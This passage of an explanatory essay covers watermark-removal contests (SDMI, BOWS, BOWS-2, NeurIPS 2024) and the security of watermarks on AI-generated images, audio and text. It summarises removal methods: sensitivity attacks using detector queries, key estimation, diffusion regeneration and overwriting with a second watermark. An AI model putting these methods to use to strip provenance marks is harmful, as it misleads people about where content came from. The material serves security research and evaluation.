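For the first six weeks, nobody removed the mark from all three pictures. The organisers then raised the limit to 5,000 queries a day, partly to let entrants try sensitivity attacks, and later lowered it to 3,000 because Westfeld was uploading so much. At 3,000 a day, 100,000 queries take just over a month. The organisers counted queries by internet address and recorded Westfeld using more than one. BOWS-2 also began with a limit of 30 queries a day and later removed it to allow sensitivity attacks, according to *Fast Determination of Sensitivity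 in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* (2009).

| | First phase, design secret | Second phase, design public |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses | More than 300 | More than 100 |
| Pictures uploaded | 72,074 | 721,734 |
| Successful uploads | 10,034 (13.9%) | 20,666 (2.9%) |
| Entrants who beat all three pictures | 10 | 17 |
| Best average PSNR (decibels) | 39.22 | 58.07 |

The success rate fell in the second phase because, in a sensitivity attack, the attacker deliberately submits many pictures that still contain the mark. Piva and Barni (2007) concluded in *Design and analysis of the first BOWS Contest* that this attack was the contest's most successful.

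A strict query limit would have made the best scores impractical, but an attacker who only had to pass the 30-decibel test needed far fewer queries. Comesaña and Pérez-González report that John Earl, another entrant, used a faster variant that reached about 35 to 38 decibels with slightly more than 1,500 queries. Even that would take around 50 days at 30 queries a day. It was also possible to pass without a sensitivity attack. Westfeld first used the oracle to find which patterns carried the mark. Just before the first phase ended, he removed the mark at 31.6 to 35.9 decibels by adjusting those patterns to smooth away the visible block edges that the watermark had left in the pictures.

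The organisers also wanted to know whether publishing the design would help attackers. The best score rose by almost 19 decibels after publication, but this is weak evidence that publication caused the rise. All of the gain came from Westfeld, who thought he could have reached the same quality without the published paper, though knowing the design saved time. Without him, the best score in the second phase would have been 36.76 decibels, lower than the winning score in the first. The success of the blind attack also suggests that secrecy mainly slows attackers down.

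### How surviving absurd damage revealed the design

A Binghamton University team won the first phase, when the design was still secret, with a PSNR of 39.22 decibels. Its leader, Scott Craver, was one of the researchers who had beaten SDMI's music watermarks. This time he had no unmarked copies to compare with the marked ones, but he had a much better oracle. SDMI's oracle often took hours, and its rejections came without reasons. The BOWS oracle took seconds, accepted any picture of the right size and format, and reported the PSNR separately from whether the mark was detected.

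*Estimation of Information Hiding Algorithms and Parameters* (Craver, 2007) explains how the team used these advantages to identify the design before trying to remove the mark. They did the opposite of what the contest asked and damaged the pictures as badly as they could while keeping the mark. For each place where a designer might have hidden it, they left that part of the picture alone and wrecked the rest. If the detector still found the mark, their guess was probably right.

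The most revealing test shifted the brightness of each 8-by-8-pixel block by a separate amount, chosen to do as much harm as possible. This left the differences between pixels inside each block unchanged. The picture's PSNR fell to 3.94 decibels, with a typical pixel off by about 160 steps out of 255, yet the oracle still reported a watermark. Hardly any mark could survive this unless it was in the patterns within those blocks.

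The team then erased different sets of patterns from every block and noted the largest sets they could remove without losing the mark. The 12 remaining patterns exactly matched those in the published design. Craver and colleagues report that identifying a design by human judgement took dozens of queries. The work went quickly because they knew where designers usually hide watermarks.

The team made thousands of queries by hand to remove the mark. They amplified the largest coefficients until the mark disappeared, then restored them one at a time, keeping a change only if undoing it brought the mark back. In one picture, multiplying just four coefficients by 3.55 was enough, which was surprising because the mark was spread over 49,152 coefficients. After the organisers published the design, the team attributed this to the Viterbi decoder, which a few large spikes seemed to disrupt easily.

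Craver calls a mark's ability to survive absurd damage "superrobustness" and considers it a security flaw. Nobody needs a watermark to outlast the picture it protects, and each kind of damage it survives is a clue to where the mark is. The team later wrote a program that gathers such clues automatically. It keeps adding random noise to a picture, undoing any step that loses the mark, until the picture has drifted far along the detector's boundary. The program can then estimate the detector's threshold by comparing two such pictures. It needed about 1,000 queries for a test detector that used 500 numbers.

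A detector could reject pictures that look nothing like the original, but its designer would have to define what counts as too different. Changing the watermark would not solve the problem, because any mark that uses only part of a picture can survive the destruction of the rest.

### Robustness and security

Eight years before the BOWS results, Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn warned in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems* (1998) that watermarks needed to survive more than ordinary processing. The music industry's international federation had asked in 1997 for marks that could withstand a long list of operations, including compression, added noise and conversion to analogue and back. Many of the first watermarks could survive basic operations like these one at a time. The Cambridge researchers studied how each kind of mark worked and looked for a change that would defeat it.

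Some audio watermarks hid their information in samples chosen by a secret key. In what they called a "jitter" attack, researchers cut the sound into chunks of 500 samples and dropped or repeated one sample in each. Listeners could barely notice the change, but it made the detector read the wrong samples. The warp that later defeated SDMI's technology F worked in much the same way. Jitter failed against echo hiding, a method related to SDMI's technology A, so the researchers estimated the delay of each echo from the marked sound alone and then cancelled the echo.

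Their "mosaic" attack cut a marked picture into small pieces and placed them side by side on a web page, where they looked exactly like the original. A program searching the web for marked pictures would find only the pieces, each too small to hold a readable mark. The attack is perfect by PSNR because it changed no pixels, so there is no error to measure.

The researchers also released StirMark, a free program for testing image watermarks. It stretches, shears, shifts and rotates a picture by amounts too small to notice, then recalculates the pixels, as if somebody had printed and scanned the picture. A fuller version also bends the picture slightly and compresses it. In one example, a watermark's score fell from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the detector's threshold. Petitcolas and colleagues proposed treating any mark that failed StirMark at its default settings as unacceptably easy to break,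 which ruled out most commercial products.

Passing StirMark was only a minimum standard. The test applies the same kinds of distortion to every watermark, so a designer can prepare for them, but an attacker can invent a distortion for one particular mark. The researchers left open whether any watermark could survive a distortion chosen to defeat it.

A watermark is robust if it survives changes made without the mark in mind, and secure if it survives an opponent trying to defeat it. In the geometric picture, robustness depends on how often an ordinary change carries a file across a wall, while security depends on how close the nearest wall is and how hard it is to find. The BOWS mark was very robust to noise and dimming, but there was a wall nearby, and an oracle helped attackers find it.

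Attackers can also bypass the watermark. Petitcolas and colleagues describe an attack on PictureMarc, a watermarking program that came with Adobe Photoshop. Each customer had an ID and a two-digit password, and the attacker used a debugging tool to switch off the password check. Anyone could then mark pictures under another customer's name or overwrite existing marks.

Some researchers use "security" more narrowly, to mean how well a watermark protects its secret key. Someone who learns the key can remove the mark, read its message and forge it on other pictures. BOWS was also insecure in this sense. Comesaña and Pérez-González downloaded a public version of the watermarking program and tried keys one by one on all three pictures, looking for a key that produced the same message each time. After nine days on a shared computer, they found the key, 7168, and the message, "BOWS*", without needing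 to query the oracle.

A long key does not stop a sensitivity attack, which can remove a mark without ever learning the key. Bas and Furon measure security by how hard it is to guess a key that works as well as the real one, and they calculate that the BOWS-2 system had an effective key length of 128 bits, far too long to guess. They also find that a watermark can be secure in this sense without being less robust.

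## What can a public challenge prove, and what can it not?

Calling a watermark secure means claiming that it withstands every attack an opponent has the resources to try. One working attack disproves that claim, at least for the detector, files and quality standard in that contest. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the watermark is secure, because the attacker may have lacked time, information or skill.

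How much weaker depends on the contestants. Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that somebody could remove a new watermark, and that a contest would expose such a weakness with probability d. If nobody breaks the mark, the chance that it is weak falls to

0.9(1 − d) / [0.9(1 − d) + 0.1].

If d is 0.95, the answer is 31%, so the experts have learned a lot. If d is 0.3, the answer is 86%, which is hardly lower than before.

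A member of the BOWS steering committee also worried that a contest without a winner could look like a publicity stunt for watermarking. Le Guelvouit, Furon and Cayre (2008) recall in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that they spoke to this member about a month into the contest. By then, entrants had submitted only about 1,000 pictures, too few entrants were good hackers, and nobody had beaten all three images.

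### Less information, less time and a narrower goal

Craver and colleagues pointed out that entrants in the SDMI challenge knew less than a real pirate would. Critics quoted by eWeek said that companies running such challenges normally disclose far more. Since a real attacker would have an easier job, a break under these handicaps is stronger evidence that a system is weak, but surviving the challenge is weaker evidence that it is secure.

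The three-week limit had the same effect. Salon's *Is the SDMI boycott backfiring?* (2000) reported 150 uploads by 27 September, and SDMI counted 447 submissions in the end. If both figures count the same thing, about two-thirds of the entries arrived in the last eleven days. In the three-month first phase of BOWS, most of the successful attacks came in the final three or four days, according to ECRYPT's proceedings. Some entrants may have held their results until the deadline. But nobody broke the watermark in all three pictures in the first six weeks, so a three-week BOWS would have ended with it unbroken.

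SDMI also tested only the removal of the robust mark, although a pirate could instead compress a song and then repair its fragile mark. The oracles accepted only files with no detectable mark, so they would have rejected a perfect repair. Repair could well be easier than removal, because designers build a robust mark to resist removal, while a pirate who knows the fragile pattern only has to put it back. Pirates might therefore have defeated the system even if nobody could remove the robust mark.

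### Two technologies that nobody could test properly

Technologies D and E were meant to tie a song to the CD it came on. Craver and colleagues thought the purpose was to stop people from making "mix" CDs of songs from different sources.

Technology D's authenticator was a short extra track that SDMI derived in some way from the disc's table of contents, which lists the position and length of every song. Entrants received 100 matching pairs of tables and authenticators, and 20 "rogue" track lengths that appeared in none of those tables. They had to produce the correct authenticator for a table of contents that included a rogue length.

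Entrants were supposed to be able to test the oracle for D by submitting one of SDMI's own pairs, which it should have admitted. When the Princeton-led team did this, the oracle returned "invalid". It returned the same result when the team tried other pairs, browsers and operating systems, and when they submitted pairs it should have rejected. The team told SDMI, but nobody repaired the oracle before the contest ended.

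The team studied the 100 authenticators anyway. Nearly all the sound was between 16,000 and 20,000 Hz, where people hear poorly, in 80 narrow bands. Each band seemed to hold one bit, and the 80 bits were the same 16 bits repeated five times in different orders.

Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 different authenticators. Anyone with an SDMI player could try them one by one on a home-made disc until the player accepted one, without learning how SDMI calculated them. Each authenticator takes up 9 kilobytes, so all of them would fit on a single CD.

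The real number may have been smaller still. Among the 100 samples, the team found two pairs of discs with the same 16 bits. 100 discs form 4,950 pairs, so if all 65,536 values were equally likely, the expected number of matching pairs would be 4,950/65,536, or about 0.08. Craver and colleagues put the chance of two or more matches at about 0.25%. With only about 2,900 possible values, the chance would be about 50%. The matches suggested that some of the 16 bits depended on the others, or that the formula had another weakness. The designers might also have chosen matching discs on purpose, to see whether any entrant noticed.

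Without a working oracle, the team could not test a forgery or rule out further data hidden in the signal. They therefore did not officially break D, even though they had found a flaw that would probably have been fatal in a real product.

Technology E was meant to fix another weakness in D by using the music itself as part of the check. A table of contents gives the length of each song but not what it sounds like, so a pirate could find a genuine CD with similar track lengths, copy its table and authenticator, and pad any short songs with silence. Skipping to a song might land the listener slightly off its start, but the disc would play normally from start to finish.

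For this challenge, SDMI supplied the tables of contents of 1,000 CDs but no music. Entrants could write a short script listing clips from those CDs, and the oracle would accept or reject the resulting disc. The team could have sent thousands of scripts and looked for patterns in the answers, but they considered the challenge fundamentally flawed and did not attempt it. After the contest, when the oracle was no longer available, they received hints that E might have been breakable even with so little information.

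SDMI nevertheless announced in November that one of these two technologies, D or E, had passed, according to Salon's *SDMI: We're not hacked yet* (2000). It hardly matters which one, because the Princeton-led team could not get a valid answer about D, and nobody received any music for studying E.

### The attackers who stayed away

A contest's result also depends on who enters. Don Marti, technical editor of Linux Journal, said in an open letter to Chiariglione, *Boycott hacksdmi.org*, that he would not take part. He objected to helping an industry that he believed was taking away customers' right to fair use, the limited copying that US law allows without permission. He also warned SDMI not to claim afterwards that hackers had been unable to break its system, because many of them would not have tried.

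On 18 September 2000, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called for a boycott of the SDMI challenge. It agreed that attacking security systems is vital to improving them, but did not want experts to help SDMI with this one for free. EFF repeated the call on 29 September, after meeting SDMI representatives.

Half a dozen SDMI members from technology companies told Salon anonymously that they expected all the watermarks to fail and wanted that to happen before their companies spent millions on them. They feared that if good hackers stayed away, one or two watermarks would survive by default and SDMI would treat them as proven.

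Eric Raymond, a prominent open-source advocate, gave a more worrying reason to stay away. In a letter responding to Salon (2000), he wrote that hackers would wait to break SDMI until the record and electronics companies had invested billions in it, because the companies would learn more from a more painful failure. Criminals also have a reason to wait, since an attack is worth more once people depend on the system. A $10,000 prize, shared among everyone who succeeds, may not persuade them to reveal an attack early.

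SDMI planned to use paid experts as well as volunteers. Talal Shamoon, who led its group on these technologies, recommended the contest as a project for final-year and master's students. In the same message, which Farber (2000) forwarded to a mailing list as *A public challenge*, he wrote that SDMI would also retain experts for analytic tests. Hiring experts is a sensible response to a boycott, provided they get enough access and can report bad news.

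### How SDMI counted the results

In October 2000, SDMI announced that "no proposed technology has been eliminated based on the public challenge". BetaNews' *SDMI Denies Hackers Trumped Security* (2000) quotes the three tests an attack still had to pass. The attack had to defeat the technology's purpose, be repeatable, and keep the music above a set level of quality.

Salon reported in November that attacks that passed the oracle had beaten all three watermarks still under consideration, but SDMI decided that two of the marks had survived. The attack on Verance's mark had narrowly failed the listening test. The attack on Blue Spike's mark had to work on three different songs and failed on one or two of them.

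SDMI had good reason to check that an attack was more than a fluke. But a pirate who can remove the watermark from one song in three can already share those songs and look for another way to attack the rest. Because SDMI counted a watermark as surviving when an attack worked on only some songs, its challenge tested whether somebody had produced a general-purpose removal tool within a few weeks. A record company would need to know much more before choosing a watermark for millions of players.

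The later tests may also have left out the strongest attacks. SDMI required technical documentation for a successful entry, and the Princeton-led team had not yet provided any. The team had skipped the second round partly because there was "no real value to us from a scientific perspective", Craver said at the time.

Even one of the winners, Blue Spike head Scott Moskowitz, was unconvinced. He told Salon that "all the systems that are going to be hacked will be hacked". He thought a workable watermark would need a secret cryptographic key, an approach SDMI had decided not to examine. Members from the computer and electronics industries were also sceptical, because few of their people had taken part in the final tests.

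SDMI could also use the results to pick whichever candidate did best. An employee of one watermark company told The Register (*SDMI hack*, 2000) that his firm hoped hackers would break its three rivals, since "the last man standing wins". But a contest ranks its candidates fairly only if attackers try equally hard on each. SDMI's spokesperson said the 447 submissions covered all six technologies. Without a breakdown by technology, we can't tell whether a survivor was stronger than the others or just attacked less.

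SDMI did not drop the technology that both prize-winners had beaten. According to HITS Daily Double, SDMI was still considering all five remaining technologies, and the company behind the broken one could study the attacks and strengthen its design.

In May 2001, SDMI's members met in Amsterdam and found "no consensus for adoption of any combination of the proposed technologies". Their statement, quoted in The Register's *Dead in the watermark, SDMI turns to chips, players?*, listed resistance to attack as one factor alongside performance, efficiency and sound quality. SDMI's spokesman, Paul Jessop, told the trade paper TWICE that no combination met everyone's needs and that the group required near-unanimity. In his memoir, Chiariglione blamed the technologies for failing to meet requirements such as inaudibility to the "golden ears".

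The public challenge was therefore only one of several reasons for the deadlock. TWICE's *SDMI Indefinitely Postpones A Reevaluation Of Its Future* reported that SDMI had planned to discuss its future in September but postponed the meeting indefinitely. A spokeswoman said it would be "premature to meet with the marketplace in flux".

### Scoring the damage

SDMI's standard for sound quality was vague. In its rejection email, SDMI required entrants to remove the protection "without adversely affecting the underlying music". The Register noted that this gave the judges more latitude than the rumoured standard of a 64-kilobit MP3. A formula such as PSNR avoids that problem because entrants can calculate their scores before submitting.

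But a clear formula can reward the wrong attacks. In Westfeld's comparison, the 30-decibel minimum in BOWS ruled out a barely visible one-pixel shift but allowed a picture with obvious damage to the sky. It also mostly excluded slight rotations, which a pirate would willingly use.

It also allowed some ugly pictures to pass. One member of Le Guelvouit's team spent two days erasing and shuffling the coefficients that he thought held the mark, adjusting the settings by hand for each picture. His pictures averaged 30.59 decibels and passed, even though they had blocky distortions that the team itself called very annoying to the eye.

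A colleague recognised the church in one of the BOWS pictures from a paper by one of the organisers, which showed the same photograph with a different watermark. He matched its position, size and contrast to the contest's version and submitted it. It scored 37.35 decibels, higher than the team managed on the other two pictures with an attack based on theory. The oracle counted the watermark as removed, although he had replaced the picture. This was a success under the rules, but it did not show how well the mark would protect a photograph with no other copy in circulation.

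Westfeld defended PSNR as good enough for the contest. Although the formula penalised geometric attacks, they scored about 10 decibels higher than noise, dimming and cropping, so the scoring had not reversed the order of the attacks he compared. The strongest attacks also got the best scores. This is reassuring about the attacks people tried, but entrants had little reason to develop attacks that would score poorly under the formula.

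The result also depended on how the contest defined "removed". The BOWS mark contained a short message, and the detector reported a mark only if it read that message correctly. Le Guelvouit and colleagues considered this a mistake in a contest that was supposed to test only whether a mark was present. An attacker could concentrate the damage where a single bit was hidden, and one wrong bit was enough to make the detector report no mark. The researchers thought this explained why Westfeld could make the detector miss the mark in a picture by changing just three coefficients. His attack proved that the detector was weak, but a detector that looked for any trace of the mark might have been harder to fool.

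### Is it worth attacking a secret design?

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* recounts that one of its three authors, apparently Teddy Furon, at first refused on principle to enter BOWS. He had once heard a leading cryptographer explain why he turned down requests to break mystery ciphers: "I am not a bounty hunter, I am a researcher." On this view, solving the puzzle of an undisclosed design teaches little about any other system, whereas a successful attack on a public design can reveal a flaw in an idea that other people use. Furon told a committee member that the organisers should disclose the method. The member replied that the contest was open to everybody, not only to watermarking researchers.

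By the end, the author had changed his mind and apologised. He concluded that attacks with a strong theoretical basis work well in practice. His team had adapted an earlier analysis that treats a watermark as a message sent over a noisy channel. The attacker tries to reduce how much information can get through while damaging the picture as little as possible. For each coefficient, the attacker calculates whether to erase it or to add a chosen amount of noise and scale down the result. This removed the mark from two pictures at 34 to 35 decibels, and the team finished third.

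His example is a weak argument for secret designs, however, because the team had already learned the design. Several months before the contest, a team member overheard an organiser asking Gwenaël Doërr, a designer of the method, when "it" would be ready. He later sat next to Doërr at a conference dinner, kept Doërr's wine glass full and got him to confirm the method and the coefficients it used. The team then focused its theoretical attack on those coefficients.

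The story also makes it harder to tell from the two phases of BOWS whether publishing the design helped attackers, because some entrants had guessed the design before it was published. The authors suspected that others had too, since few people improved their scores once it was public.

The winners' work provides the better argument for secrecy. *How we broke the BOWS watermark* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007) outlines their general method for identifying an unknown design, which they would not have needed if the organisers had published the design. Real attackers often start without the design too, so a secret contest can show how well secrecy holds up. A public contest is a better test of the watermark itself.

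The BOWS organisers wanted to discover new attacks and see how difficult their watermark was to break. They did not present the contest as proof that the watermark was good. Finding attacks and gauging difficulty are more modest aims than choosing a product, and a contest can achieve them even if its conditions are imperfect.

### Broken Arrows under three sets of conditions

BOWS-2 came closest to a natural experiment on how much the conditions matter. Its organisers kept the same watermarking scheme, Broken Arrows, designed by Furon and Patrick Bas, while giving attackers more help.

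*Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) outlines how the Broken Arrows watermark works. A program first describes a picture as a list of wavelet coefficients, which capture detail at several scales. It then uses a secret key to reduce them to a much shorter list of numbers, which can be thought of as an arrow pointing in some direction. The key also defines several other directions, each the centre of a cone. To mark the picture, the program chooses the nearest cone and moves the picture's arrow as far inside it as the distortion limit allows.

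The detector measures the angle θ between the picture's arrow and the centre k of the cone, where k has length 1:

cos θ = |r·k| / |r|.

The detector reports a mark if the angle is small enough. Dimming a picture shortens the arrow but doesn't change its direction, so the detector still reports the mark.

The cones can be surprisingly wide. In a space with M dimensions, the chance that a random arrow falls within an angle θ of a given centre line is

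1 − I(½, (M − 1)/2),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function evaluated at cos²θ. Gesny and Giboulot's version uses 128 dimensions and 50 cones. By this formula, each cone can extend about 62 degrees from its centre line and the detector will still wrongly report a mark in only about one unmarked picture in a million. Wide cones leave plenty of room for ordinary damage. Nearly all random arrows still miss them, since in so many dimensions they are almost perpendicular to the centre line.

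The designers gave the detection regions irregular, partly random shapes to defend against sensitivity attacks. They also tested the scheme on 2,000 images with ordinary processing, and *Broken Arrows* called the scheme's robustness a promising basis for the contest.

*Fraternal Twins* (2017), a paper comparing attacks on watermarks with attacks on machine learning, describes the contest's three episodes. In the first, attackers had three marked pictures, no description of the scheme and 30 detector queries a day. In the second, the organisers removed the daily limit. In the third, they published the scheme and released 10,000 pictures containing the same watermark.

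*Better security levels for broken arrows* (Xie, Furon and Fontaine, 2010) reports that Broken Arrows looked very robust in the first episode, but that attackers found security flaws in the second and third, when they could study many pictures marked with the same key. Furon had helped design the scheme, so he had little reason to exaggerate its problems.

Unlimited queries let Westfeld get around the irregular boundaries, as he explains in *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2*. Each query can reveal at most one bit about the watermark. An attacker limited to 30 queries a day therefore learns at most 30 bits a day, which is very little when the secret involves thousands of coefficients.

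Attackers could also use the 10,000 pictures to estimate the secret key. *Two key estimation techniques for the broken arrows watermarking scheme* (Bas and Westfeld, 2009) describes methods for doing this. The textbook watermark shows why many examples help. If a designer adds the same secret sequence to 10,000 unrelated pictures, averaging them shrinks the picture content to about a hundredth of its usual strength but leaves the sequence intact. Broken Arrows does not add one fixed pattern to every picture, so estimating its key requires more sophisticated statistics. Still, with enough marked files, attackers may be able to estimate a key that is far too long to guess.

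The experiment does not show how much each change contributed, because the third episode gave attackers both the design and the extra pictures, and by then they had also had more time to learn. But the organisers did not weaken the watermark between episodes, so it resisted attacks well in the first episode at least partly because attackers lacked something they later had.

The contest also helped its designers, who modified the embedding method after the first episode to resist the worst attack that entrants had found. Xie and colleagues later proposed three countermeasures to the attacks on the key, and concluded that the flaws made Broken Arrows unsuitable for fingerprinting, in which a company gives each customer a differently marked copy to trace leaks. A company that reused one key across a large catalogue would give pirates much the same advantage that the organisers gave entrants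 in the third episode.

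## Are watermarks for AI-generated content harder to remove?

SDMI wanted its watermark to stop people from playing copied music. Watermarks are now also used to label AI-generated pictures, sound and text. These newer watermarks survive ordinary processing very well, but researchers can still remove most of them when they try. Attackers who have the detector can remove some of them more easily than they could remove a design from 2008.

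One reason for the revival is Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to mark their systems' output so that machines can recognise it. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the European market, as Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. It is unclear from that wording whether "robust" covers deliberate attack.

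The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary guide to meeting the duty. Its drafters concluded that in most cases no single technique meets all four requirements. Companies that sign the code therefore put two marks on most files: digitally signed metadata (information stored alongside the content) and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it gets only the watermark.

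### How a neural watermark learns

The designers of the BOWS watermarks chose where to hide the signal. In most modern designs, two neural networks work this out during training. An embedder takes a picture and a message and returns a nearly identical picture, and a decoder tries to read the message back. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The embedder hides a random message in a picture.
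2. The training program alters the marked picture with a change from a list, such as compression, blurring or cropping.
3. The decoder guesses the message.
4. The program adjusts both networks slightly, so that the decoder makes fewer mistakes and the mark becomes harder to see.

Over many rounds this makes the following quantity as small as possible:

average over x, m and t of [ error(D(t(E(x, m))), m) + λ·difference(E(x, m), x) ].

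Here x is the picture, m is the message, t is the change from the list, E is the embedder, and D is the decoder. The number λ sets the weight of visibility relative to reliability.

Watermarks withstand benign changes better than deliberate ones because the networks are trained for average performance on a list of changes at their usual strengths. An attacker looks for the smallest change of any kind that makes the decoder fail on one particular picture, and training doesn't penalize that weakness unless it resembles something on the list.

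Attackers can also use the calculation in step 4. To adjust the embedder, the program has to calculate how each pixel affects the decoder's error. Anyone with a copy of the decoder can do the same calculation and change each pixel to increase the error instead. Westfeld needed about 100,000 queries per picture to find a similar direction in BOWS.

Designers can train a watermark against a longer and harsher list of changes. *MusicMark* (Yun, Yun and colleagues, 2026) trains a watermark for AI-generated music against ten. Most are ordinary, such as noise, filtering, echo, a change of speed and MP3 compression. Others are more severe, including a neural codec that rebuilds the sound from a compact description and a "cover song" that gives the singer a different voice. MusicMark substantially outperformed older designs on changes like these. But the designer has to choose the list before the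 attacker starts. StirMark's distortions were also a fixed set that watermark designers could prepare for.

### Erasing the Invisible

The 2024 NeurIPS contest had a prize pool of $7,000 and closed on 7 November, according to its website, *Erasing the Invisible* (2024). Entrants chose between two tracks, each with 300 watermarked images. Those in the "beige-box" track knew which watermarking method the organisers had used but not its settings, while those in the black-box track knew nothing about the method.

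The scoring was stricter about appearance than in BOWS. The organisers combined eight measures of image quality, including PSNR and several meant to track what a viewer notices, and people checked the final rankings. For the detection score, they set each detector's threshold to falsely flag about one unmarked image in a thousand. Ding and the other organisers report that, of the 298 teams, the top five in each track removed the mark from at least 89% of the images on average while keeping image quality high.

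A team from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence won both tracks. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) describe the team's methods in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*. After the team's attacks, the detectors found the watermark in only 4.3% of the black-box images and 3.7% of the beige-box images.

Half the beige-box images carried a version of StegaStamp, a 2020 design. The team made its own StegaStamp-marked images and used them to retrain an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The retrained network rebuilt pictures without a readable mark, and a second stage restored their colour and contrast. The other half carried a variant of Tree-Ring, which places its mark while the image is being generated, and the team defeated it by shifting the images slightly sideways.

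In the black-box track, the team sorted the images by eye into four groups, according to the traces the watermarks had left. It then redrew each group with a diffusion model, which generates images by turning noise into a picture step by step. The team added some noise to each image and used the model to remove it, which kept the scene but replaced much of the fine detail where the watermark was.

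These attacks differ from the ones that won BOWS. This time, entrants could check their scores on the leaderboard only five times a day, which is far too little feedback for a sensitivity attack. The winners instead used public AI models already trained on pictures. Limiting queries is a weak defence against this kind of attack because it hardly uses the detector. The winners' rebuilt StegaStamp pictures had an average PSNR of 28 decibels, below the minimum in BOWS, although the team saw little difference from the originals.

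The contest doesn't show how much knowing the watermarking method helps an attacker. The winners did almost equally well in both tracks, but the tracks used different images, and the third-placed team in the black-box track removed more watermarks than the third-placed team in the beige-box track. The beige-box watermarks were also research designs, so a high removal rate for them doesn't apply directly to a company's private watermark.

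### Two modern watermarks against one from 2008

Contests also can't show whether watermarks have improved, because each one tests different watermarks. Gesny and Giboulot directly compared Broken Arrows, the cone-based scheme from BOWS-2, with two neural watermarks, Videoseal and TrustMark.

The researchers marked 200 photographs, each 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with each scheme and scaled every mark to the same strength, a PSNR of 42 decibels. TrustMark normally carries a 100-bit message and Videoseal a 256-bit one, while Broken Arrows only signals that a mark is present. The researchers therefore turned the neural decoders of TrustMark and Videoseal into yes-or-no detectors and set all three schemes to allow one false alarm in a million unmarked pictures. They then gave attackers four levels of knowledge. In the table, a higher PSNR means an attacker can remove the mark with less damage to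 the image.

| What the attacker has | Broken Arrows | Neural watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| The whole detector | Every mark removed at about 40 dB | Videoseal removed at around 60 dB |
| 2,000 yes-or-no answers | Needed a PSNR nearly 15 dB lower | Much easier to remove |
| A substitute judge, but no detector | Safest at 35 dB or more | Videoseal safer if the attacker accepts more damage |
| No feedback at all | Survived until 30 dB or less | The same, with Videoseal slightly ahead |

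The 20-decibel gap under full access means that removing Broken Arrows required about 100 times as much squared error as removing the neural marks. This was even though the comparison favoured the neural marks, because the attacker on Broken Arrows also received its secret key. Videoseal and TrustMark have no secret key, so anyone who obtains the detector can erase the mark or copy it to another picture.

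The attack on Videoseal caused about a sixtieth of the squared error that adding the mark had caused, whereas removing Broken Arrows did slightly more damage than adding it. Gesny and Giboulot attribute the difference to "blind spots" in neural detectors. Training covers a limited set of pictures, so almost any marked picture can be changed slightly in ways the detector never learned to handle.

The black-box result surprised the researchers. The attack they used works best on detectors with nearly flat boundaries, yet it made slow progress against Broken Arrows, which has such a boundary. Its first successful alteration of a picture already did more damage than its first success against Videoseal, and 2,000 queries were not enough to make up the difference.

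Videoseal did better when attackers had no detector and accepted visible damage. One such attack repeatedly shrank the picture, passed it through an autoencoder and enlarged it, using a quality score to decide when to stop. This removed the medium-scale detail where Broken Arrows hides most of its signal. A different attack used a model trained to judge whether a picture looks natural. It worked well on TrustMark, less well on Videoseal and not at all on Broken Arrows.

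Without feedback, attackers could affect the watermarks only by redrawing the picture or compressing it to a JPEG quality of 5 out of 100, and only TrustMark did badly under that compression. Videoseal and Broken Arrows were therefore nearly equal by the usual robustness tests, and large differences appeared only when an attacker could target the watermark.

The comparison has important limits. The researchers did not test rotation, cropping or other geometric changes, which modern watermarks usually handle and the older scheme might not. They also did not test the long messages that neural watermarks were built to carry. They gave every picture a new key, so they didn't test the weakness that attackers found in Broken Arrows during BOWS-2, when 10,000 pictures shared one key. Both researchers have published with Teddy Furon, a designer of Broken Arrows. The results are good evidence that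 neural training did not improve security, but they don't show that the older scheme is a safe choice.

### A second watermark can erase the first

Some attackers don't need to know anything about detectors. Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, noticed that embedding a watermark and removing one are almost the same problem, because in both a program looks for an invisible change that moves a detector's score. They therefore tried to erase watermarks by adding another one, using free software that an ordinary internet user could run.

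The researchers tested eight watermarks on two sets of images, and could also use six of the watermarks as attacks. For most watermarks added to finished images, the most damaging attack was adding the same watermark again with a different message. They also trained a classifier to identify which of the eight watermarks, if any, an image carried. It was right 95% of the time on images like its training data and 88% of the time on a different collection, so an attacker doesn't have to know the method in advance.

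The full attack, including the classifier's mistakes, cut detection to below 5% for Pixel Seal, Stable Signature and Videoseal on the second collection. Detectors still found 22% of StegaStamp marks, 28% of Tree-Ring marks and 46% of ZoDiac marks. They also found WAM in 86% of the images and RoSteALS in 99%, but read only 71% and 75% of the message bits correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers judged both messages unrecoverable. Someone could therefore still use RoSteALS to learn whether a picture is AI-generated, but not which company or user made it.

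Other researchers have found the same effect. *FiLM-CAM* (2026) reports that overwriting the marks in 1,000 images once reduced the share of bits read correctly to 50% for TrustMark and Pixel Seal, the same as guessing, and to 54% for InvisMark. The twice-marked images still had a PSNR above 39 decibels. The benchmark *WARP* (2026) also found that most marks do not survive a second application of the same method. Stable Signature withstood marks from a related embedder in *WARP*, but ZoDiac erased it in Bulychev and colleagues' tests, so its resistance evidently depends on which second mark the attacker picks.

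*WaterVIB* (2026) proposes that a watermarking service should refuse to mark any picture that already has a mark. This simple defence works only if everybody has to use the service, because it can't stop someone who has downloaded the embedder.

### Speech and music

Watermarks for synthetic speech show the same pattern. In *How Fragile Is Your Watermark?*, Kumara (2026) criticises the usual practice of testing every scheme with the same fixed list of distortions. Kumara instead compared clips before and after marking, worked out where each mark was, and chose an attack to suit. The Princeton-led team had done the same with SDMI's Files 1 and 2. An attacker today can get before-and-after pairs by sending recordings to a watermarking service, or make an unlimited number with a free embedder.

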